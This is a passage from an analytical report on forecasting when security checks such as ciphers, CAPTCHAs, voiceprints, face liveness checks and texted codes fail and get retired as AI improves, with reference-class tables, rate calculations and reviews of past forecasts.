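The browser makers and the card industry could act because they controlled something the users of the old check needed, and neither had to pay for most of the replacement work. National regulators have similar power over voice checks, but each would have to decide separately. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the EU's AI Act should have rules on identity verification but lacks them.

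Google's reCAPTCHA dominates the CAPTCHA market, so Google could retire its picture puzzles on most websites that use them. But the puzzles take up visitors' time, not Google's or the websites'.

### Keeping a weak check as one layer

Banks often argue that no single check has to be strong. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Adam Gill of Stearns Bank argues for keeping biometric checks and combining them with things a customer knows and has. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the consultancy Datos Insights, agrees that voice checks can be fooled but says an extra layer makes a fraudster's job harder. The article also reports a spring 2025 survey of 125 executives, in which a third said they had encountered deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing and 20% had no formal plan. Neither the opinions nor the survey measures how much a voice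 check adds to security.

The evidence is better for text codes. In 2019 Periwinkle Doerfler and colleagues, working with Google's login records, found that a code texted to a user's phone stopped every automated break-in, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. An approval prompt on the phone stopped 90% of targeted attacks. Text codes were still stopping most attacks five years after a way to break them was published, though the figures are probably lower today because criminals now have ready-made tools for relaying codes. In one experiment in the study, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it.

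Layers help most when they fail independently. Suppose a voice check accepts 10% of cloned voices and a fraudster knows the customer's PIN in 20% of cases. If the two are unrelated, 2% of attempts pass both. If the fraudster attacks only customers whose PIN has already leaked, the PIN adds no protection and 10% pass. The Reserve Bank of India's rules require that the compromise of one factor not affect the reliability of the other. In the German thefts, the criminals had collected the password before they intercepted the code, so customers lost money despite having two layers.

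A weak layer can also do harm if a bank relaxes other protections because of it. At Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, for example, the voiceprint is meant to replace security questions and passwords.

An official at the Philippine central bank said in late 2025 that banks "can still do OTPs" as long as other methods make up for the weaknesses, according to The Philippine Star's *BSP FOLLOWS THROUGH TO GO BEYOND OTPS*. That position is defensible given the evidence, but it makes the retirement date less clear-cut than a table would suggest.

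### What the replacements assume

Passkeys are the main candidate to replace passwords and texted codes. The customer's phone or computer creates a pair of keys for each website, gives the site the public one and keeps the secret one. At login, the site sends a fresh random message and the device signs it. The signature is valid only for the website the device is connected to, so a look-alike site gets nothing it can use elsewhere, even if the customer doesn't notice the fake. Temoshok and colleagues call this phishing resistance, and they require services at their middle level of assurance to offer it as an option.

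A passkey replaces an assumption about people with assumptions about devices and mathematics. The device must keep the secret key safe. If Apple, Google or a password manager copies the key between a customer's devices, an attacker could get in through the customer's account with that company, so at its highest assurance level NIST allows only keys that can't leave the device. Most passkeys also sign with elliptic curves, so the move to post-quantum cryptography will require replacing them. People who lose all their devices need a way to recover their accounts. NIST bans emailed login codes but not emailed recovery codes, so an attacker may use account recovery to bypass the passkey.

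Passkeys don't protect a customer who willingly sends money to a fraudster. The EU text has a simpler safeguard for part of that problem. When a customer raises a spending limit by phone or app, the new limit takes effect after four hours by default. Philippine banks must limit transactions for 24 hours after a change of phone number. A delay works no matter how convincing the impostor's voice is, as long as the victim notices in time.

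Device attestation, the signed statement that a phone is genuine and unmodified, depends on nobody having extracted the manufacturer's keys and on the manufacturer's definition of "unmodified" being fair. The Philippine rules require banks to keep their apps off altered phones and phones with outdated software, which can exclude people with little money, who often own old phones. Privacy campaigners and browser makers have objected to attestation on the open web because it would let a few companies decide which devices are accepted. In November 2023, after such criticism, Google dropped a proposal to bring it to websites. NIST recommends attestation for government staff and contractors but leaves it optional for services to the public.

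Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signed agent traffic, lets a shop admit AI agents without guessing whether a visitor is a person. The shop learns from the signature which company runs the agent, assuming nobody stole the signing key, but not whether the customer behind the agent is a tout. Software that doesn't sign its traffic looks the same as before, and websites may shut out small developers by admitting only agents from companies they recognise.

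Personhood credentials are digital proofs that the holder is a real person, which CAPTCHAs were supposed to establish. As Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described them in 2024, an issuer gives each person only one credential, and websites can't link a person's visits to each other or to a name, even with the issuer's help. Cryptography can prevent the linking, but limiting each person to one credential depends on the issuer inspecting documents or bodies, so forged licences and copied faces become a problem again at enrolment.

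Holders can also lend or sell their credentials, as people already sell CAPTCHA answers. Limiting each person to one credential would still raise a tout's costs, because a hundred accounts would need a hundred willing people, whereas one paid worker can solve a hundred CAPTCHAs.

Most objections to personhood credentials are about that first condition. World, the project Altman co-founded, enrols people by scanning their irises. Kenya suspended World's registrations in 2023, and Spain's data protection regulator ordered the project to stop collecting data in March 2024. Using government documents instead avoids the scans, but it excludes people who have no documents and gives the state a say in who counts as a person online. Allowing several issuers reduces that power, but each extra issuer lets one person hold another credential.

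## How can the failure of the remaining checks be forecast?

A bank deciding whether to renew its voiceprint software wants to know how likely AI is to break it, and by when. The simplest way to estimate both is to treat past failures of security checks as a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one.

### Fourteen checks in one table

Where a check has two retirement dates, the last column gives the lag for each and names the users it binds.

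| Check | First academic break | Practical exploit | Exploit lag (years) | Retirement lag (years), and whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1992 | July 1998 | 6 | 7, US federal agencies |
| Triple DES | No single date | 2016 | Not counted | 7, new data at US federal agencies |
| MD5 | August 2004 | December 2008 | 4 | 5, certificates on Windows |
| SHA-1 | February 2005 | February 2017 | 12 | −0.1, certificates in Chrome; more than 9 (censored), some federal uses |
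| WEP | 2001 | August 2001 | Less than 1 | 9, shops that accept cards |
| AES-128 | August 2011 | None | More than 15 (censored) | Not started |
| Distorted-text CAPTCHA | 2003 | Autumn 2008 | 5 | 9, users of reCAPTCHA v1 |
| Google's image grid | 2016 | 2016 | Less than 1 | More than 10 (censored) |
| reCAPTCHA v3 scoring | 2019 | July 2026 at the latest | 7 at most | Censored, start date uncertain |
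| Voiceprint | 1999 | February 2023 | 24 | 2, US federal agencies; more than 3 (censored), banks |
| Laptop face login | February 2009 | February 2009 | Less than 1 | Unknown |
| Face login with a camera-only liveness check | August 2016 | August 2016 | Less than 1 | More than 10 (censored) |
| Remote liveness service | 2022 | 2022 | Less than 1 | More than 4 (censored) |
| Text-message codes | 2014 | April 2016 | About 1 | 10, UAE banks; more than 10 (censored), US federal agencies |

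Triple DES has no exploit lag because its weakness comes with any 64-bit block, and no particular paper discovered it.

### From dates to a probability

To estimate how often a laboratory break turns into a practical exploit, count the exploits and divide by the number of years in which one could have happened:

rate = events ÷ total years observed

chance within t years = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

The second formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of a first exploit within five years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. This is less than 50% (five times 0.1) because a check can have its first exploit only once.

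Thirteen of the checks have an exploit lag, and twelve of those lags have ended. Those twelve total 61.5 years, counting each lag of less than a year as half a year and reCAPTCHA v3's as the full seven years. AES-128 adds 15 years with no exploit. The rate is therefore 12 exploits in 76.5 years, or 0.157 a year, which gives a 54% chance of a practical exploit within five years of the first academic break.

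Nearly a third of those 76.5 years come from voiceprints. A forecaster could date the first voiceprint break to the Lloyds test of February 2023 instead of the 1999 laboratory experiments, if they think those experiments never broke the kind of check that banks later bought. The lag for voiceprints then falls from 24 years to less than one, and the five-year chance rises to 68%.

| How the cases are coded | Exploits | Years observed | Chance within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
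|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice first broken in 1999 | 12 | 76.5 | 15% | 54% | 79% |
| Voice first broken in 2023 | 12 | 53 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| Voice in 1999, plus five imaginary ciphers like AES-128 | 12 | 151.5 | 8% | 33% | 55% |
| Voice in 1999, only checks that outlast their first year | 6 | 66 | 9% | 37% | 60% |

The row with imaginary ciphers is included because somebody chose these cases by hand, mostly from checks that eventually failed. Ciphers like AES-128, which have a theoretical break but no working attack, are easy to find. Adding five imaginary ones, each 15 years past its theoretical break, cuts the chance of failure within five years to 33%.

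The assumption of constant risk also fits badly. Five of the thirteen checks had a practical exploit less than a year after the break, while the formula predicts about two checks. In four of the five, the researchers attacked a product that was already in use, so a single paper or demonstration was both the break and the exploit. Checks that outlasted their first year faced a lower risk afterwards, about 9% a year. The chances in the last row are therefore counted from one year after each check's break.

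Assuming a constant risk leads to an estimate for AES-128 that cryptographers would reject. Fifteen years after the cipher's break, the formula still gives it a 54% chance of a practical exploit by the end of 2031, the same as for a check broken yesterday.

Twelve events are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the cases were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the five-year chance would run from about a third to three-quarters. The table supports only the loose claim that working attacks often follow a published break within five years and often don't, which isn't precise enough to choose between 37% and 68%.

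Most of the checks under pressure from AI already have a practical exploit, so the open question is when people will stop relying on them. The same formula can be used to forecast retirement. Counting the earliest retirement for each check, and leaving out laptop face login and reCAPTCHA v3 because their dates are too uncertain, there are 8 retirements in 73 years. That gives a 42% chance of retirement within five years of a practical exploit. However, some users still rely on SHA-1, voiceprints and text-message codes. Counting those three as not yet retired leaves 5 retirements in 83 years, and the chance drops to 26%. A forecast of retirement therefore has to state which users it covers.

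### A contest with 69 entries

A fairer sample would be a list fixed before anyone knew the outcomes, such as the 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its post-quantum cryptography contest. Cryptanalysts started attacking them at once. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, count eight under attack by the end of that year, some within days of publication.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 submissions until 1 November 2023, counting a submission as broken if published work showed that its smallest version was easier to attack than AES-128. Submissions count as unbroken where the literature is unclear, so the counts below are minimums. Kyber, the basis of NIST's main post-quantum encryption standard, is one unclear case. The target was 2^143 steps, and its designers estimate in their documentation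 that attacking the smallest version would take between 2^135 and 2^165.

| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions posted in 2017 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those NIST picked for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

For 20 of the 33, the attack was fast or somebody had run it. The other 13 rest on estimates of how much computation the attack would take. One of the most sudden failures was SIKE, which NIST advanced to the fourth round in 2022. A few weeks later, researchers recovered a key for its smallest version at the time in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

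In the first round, which lasted about 13 months, attacks broke 21 of the 69 submissions (30%). Bernstein cites a similar earlier estimate, based on 15 entries to the contest that produced AES, that about a third of new designs are broken within a year. Over the next five years or so, attacks broke the remaining 48 at a rate of about 6% a year. As with the exploit lags, the risk was highest at the start and then dropped. A new design that has survived a year of public attack is much safer than one that hasn't, but a one-in-four chance of failure over five years is still high for something meant to protect data for decades.

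Ten of the 28 submissions NIST picked later failed, compared with two of the 20 it passed over, so its choices did not lower the risk. Bernstein calculates that picking at random would do this badly less than 1% of the time, and suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs or that its choices attracted more attackers. His calculation treats the failures as independent, but they weren't, because one paper broke four of the ten. Bernstein co-wrote several submissions and has fought NIST in court for records of the contest, though anyone can recheck the counts.

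These figures measure the time from a design's publication to its first academic break, not the exploit lag, and most of those designs never went into service. They are a reasonable base rate for a new cryptographic scheme, but too pessimistic for a cipher that has withstood attack for 25 years. They do not apply to checks based on voices or faces.

### Extrapolating the cost of an attack

If an attack is already known but costs too much, a forecaster can estimate when it will become affordable:

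years to wait = halving time × log₂(cost today ÷ attacker's budget)

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, a fraudster can spend $1,000, and the cost halves every 18 months. The fraudster can afford the attack after about 6.6 halvings, which take ten years. If the cost halves every six months, they take a little over three years. Jesse Walker's forecast for SHA-1 used this method and came within about a year of the right date, partly because two errors cancelled.

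The method needs a known attack with a known number of steps, and it fails when somebody finds a better attack. It can't be applied to the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 because they have no public step count. For many checks against imitation, the forecast date has already passed, because CAPTCHA answers and cloned voices are cheap.

### Finding when software overtakes people

If a test is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software, it seems natural to forecast its failure by plotting both scores and seeing when they cross. The software's score should usually be extended along an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, because the odds of success tend to grow by a constant factor. Suppose software solves 10% of a type of puzzle this year and 20% next year, while people solve 90%. The software's odds of success rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. At that pace, it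 would match people about four and a half years later, compared with seven years if it gained ten points a year.

The date when software overtakes people at a test is a poor guide to when the test will fail. Attacks can be profitable long before that date, and operators may keep the test long afterwards. *STOP USING GOOGLE CAPTCHAS* (rotciv, 2020) reposts a February 2019 feature in The Verge, which reported that in 2014 Google's software could already read the hardest distorted text, while people managed only 33%. Google kept that version running for years after that. The method suits voiceprint and face checks even less, because an attack on them succeeds when a copy scores above a threshold, however well people can imitate a voice or face.

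### Asking people who should know

Expert surveys can forecast events that have no cost curve or benchmark, which is why Michele Mosca's inequality for post-quantum migration depends on them. Their record on AI is mixed and has worsened as progress has sped up.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 predictions of 352 AI researchers on 32 milestones with what had happened about six years later, and judged the overall timing "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on a set of very hard maths problems, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. But it was too low on two skills closer to what an attacker needs. On simple computer tasks, such as working through menus and forms, it was 60% against an actual 72.6%, and on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it was 20 percentage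 points too low.

By October 2026 the situation was worse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
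| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Todd chose which forecasts to score, but errors this large would also appear in a different selection.

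Todd gives two reasons the forecast was wrong. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought about scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. The same errors would make a forecast of when AI will break a CAPTCHA or a voice check too late.

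Forecasts of AI's effects on society were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Forecasts about the checks themselves

Aaron Malenfant, who led the engineering of Google's reCAPTCHA, made two predictions about when CAPTCHAs would fail. *Google Replaces CAPTCHA With reCAPTCHA* (Goldstein, 2019) reports that he had told a manager "a few years ago" that the current challenges would stop working within three to five years, which means by about 2022. The manager asked why the team wasn't already building a new system, and the team went on to build reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018. The Verge's feature reported his longer estimate that puzzles probably wouldn't be viable at all in five to ten years, or between 2024 and 2029.

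Malenfant was right about what software can do. The shorter forecast was if anything cautious, since researchers were already solving most of Google's image puzzles in 2016. But many websites still run the puzzles, so if "not viable" means that websites give them up, the shorter forecast failed. The longer one has until 2029. Malenfant also said that much of the web would move to a constant hidden test. That came true, since background scoring is now the most common kind of CAPTCHA, though Google was in a position to make it happen.

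Shorter forecasts have instead been too early. In an article apparently from 2023, Scienceline quoted a prediction that AI would solve game-like puzzles, such as turning a picture of an animal upright, in "a couple of months". The first published solver for puzzles of many types came about two years later.

The best-known forecast about face checks is about whether companies will trust them. On 1 February 2024, the research and advisory company Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026 deepfake attacks on face checks would lead 30% of enterprises to stop considering such checks reliable "in isolation". iTnews reported this under the headline *Traditional identity verification unusable by 2026*, which left out both the 30% and "in isolation", although the article gave the percentage.

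With less than a month of 2026 left, no published survey appears to have asked companies Gartner's question. The closest is the Pindrop survey reported by McConvey, which measured general worry about deepfakes and doesn't mention face checks used alone. A company could worry about deepfakes but still trust its face check, or distrust a face check used alone because it never relied on one. The prediction therefore can't be scored, and even a confirmed 30% would not measure how often the checks fail.

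A less quoted remark by Gartner's Akif Khan held up better. FutureCIO reported his warning that existing standards and tests did not cover injected deepfake video, and standards bodies in Europe and the United States have since begun to cover it. Anyone could check for that gap by reading the standards, which is easier than predicting opinion two years ahead.

Almost all these forecasters were clearer about the technology than about what would count as a check failing. A useful forecast would specify the check, the success rate, the cost and who would be using the technology. An example is that an attacker with free software will pass a given bank's voice check on at least half of attempts by a given date.

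### One model against many checks

One reason to expect shorter lags is that attackers may no longer need a separate tool for each check. A program that broke text CAPTCHAs in 2003 was useless against voiceprints, and cracking WEP did not help anyone forge a certificate. But a general model that can read pictures, produce speech, write code and operate a browser can work on several checks at once, and each new version may improve at all of them.

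The rate calculation treats every check as a separate draw, so it can mislead when checks fail together. Suppose ten checks each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is about 7%. If all ten depend on whether one capable model appears, there is a 90% chance that nothing fails and a 10% chance that everything does. The average is one failure a year in both cases, but an organisation that relies on several checks as layers is much more likely to lose all of them at once in the second.

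Submissions to the post-quantum contest have already failed in groups. Seven separate advances broke the 12 submissions that fell after the first round, with one paper breaking four and two others breaking two each. In October 2026 a wave of serious software flaws became public, which Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. These flaws were mistakes in programs, which vendors can patch, so they are only indirect evidence about security assumptions.

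Attackers may also get good tools sooner than they used to. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its use or cut off a criminal. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that these models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. On the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

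*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out.

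If these gaps last, a safeguard on a closed model gives defenders roughly three to seven months after the model's release. Most of the finished exploit lags that exceeded a year lasted at least four years. As Raschka points out, labs may reach an ability well before they release a model that has it, so defenders who hear from a lab early get more time. An average across many tasks is a poor guide to any one skill, and an open-weight model could match the best closed ones at imitating voices but be a year behind in cryptanalysis.

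### Defenders who change the test

Defenders who control a check can also change it quickly. The first known CAPTCHA, on the search engine AltaVista in 1997, cut spam submissions by 95%, according to United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI*. After distorted text failed, Google (2014) introduced the tick-box, and background scoring came next. An exploit lag measured for one version doesn't apply to the next, because each change gives attackers a new task.

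A hidden test can also vary from site to site. Malenfant told Goldstein that reCAPTCHA v3 learns how visitors normally behave on each website, so an attacker who gets a good score on one may not get one on another. Live Science reports that Plesner's team changed its internet address for every test, because solving many puzzles from one address led to harder ones or a block. Skill at recognising traffic lights does not help a model get past such defences.

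This answer works much better for CAPTCHAs than for voices or faces, because a bank can't give its customers new ones. It can add a different kind of check, but that takes a project, a budget and usually a regulator's involvement.

How soon a security check is withdrawn depends on institutions that AI has not obviously made faster. For example, when some banks stopped using text codes depended on when regulators set a deadline, and hardly at all on how good the attackers' software was.

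The time it takes to retire a broken check is therefore more likely to stay the same than the time it takes to turn a published break into a working attack. The browser makers that retired SHA-1 just in time had 12 years' notice. If working attacks start to follow published breaks within months, the same browser makers working at the same pace would finish years too late.

The December 2026 warnings are the first test of whether institutions can speed up. So far they have produced faster plans but no retirements.

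### Signs that anyone can watch

Some signs of a coming failure are visible without any attack research. Each of them has misled people before.

Public benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to follow. The most useful score is the cheapest tool's success rate over a whole session, reported with the tool's cost, because attackers retry and don't need the best model. For CAPTCHAs, the score for clicking like a person now matters more than the score for solving the puzzle, because the best models tested in mid-2026 were much worse at the clicking. If an open-weight model closed that gap, background scoring would be at risk of failing. Benchmarks can also raise false alarms, since a model may do well on a fixed set of puzzles that vendors have already replaced.

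Prices on the criminal market indicate which attacks work in practice. A low price for CAPTCHA answers means that the check is little obstacle, while an expensive or unreliable service means that it still gives some protection. Few services sell answers for hCaptcha, so more sellers and falling prices would be a warning. A price in a police report or an indictment is better evidence than a seller's advertised price, because it shows that somebody paid. For voiceprints, useful evidence would be a report that criminals paid for a cloned voice and used it on a bank's software.

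Changes in standards come later but carry more weight, because the people who write them often see evidence that the public doesn't. Drafts give the earliest notice of a change, but they can mislead, as NIST's 2016 draft did on text-message codes. A ban on new purchases, a deadline brought forward or a standard that covers an attack for the first time would suggest more than routine concern. The next change due in cryptography is NIST's revised timetable.

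Watching what operators do with their own systems also helps. A website owner who gave up distorted text in 2014, when Google announced that its software could read it, would have acted well in advance. But operators also drop products for commercial reasons, as Amazon may have done with voice identification.

The most direct evidence of whether face checks are failing is in the counts of missed forgeries that NIST requires remote identity services to keep, but these counts are private. Publishing a yearly total, without naming the services or the methods, would let outsiders see the failure rate rising before the frauds reached court.
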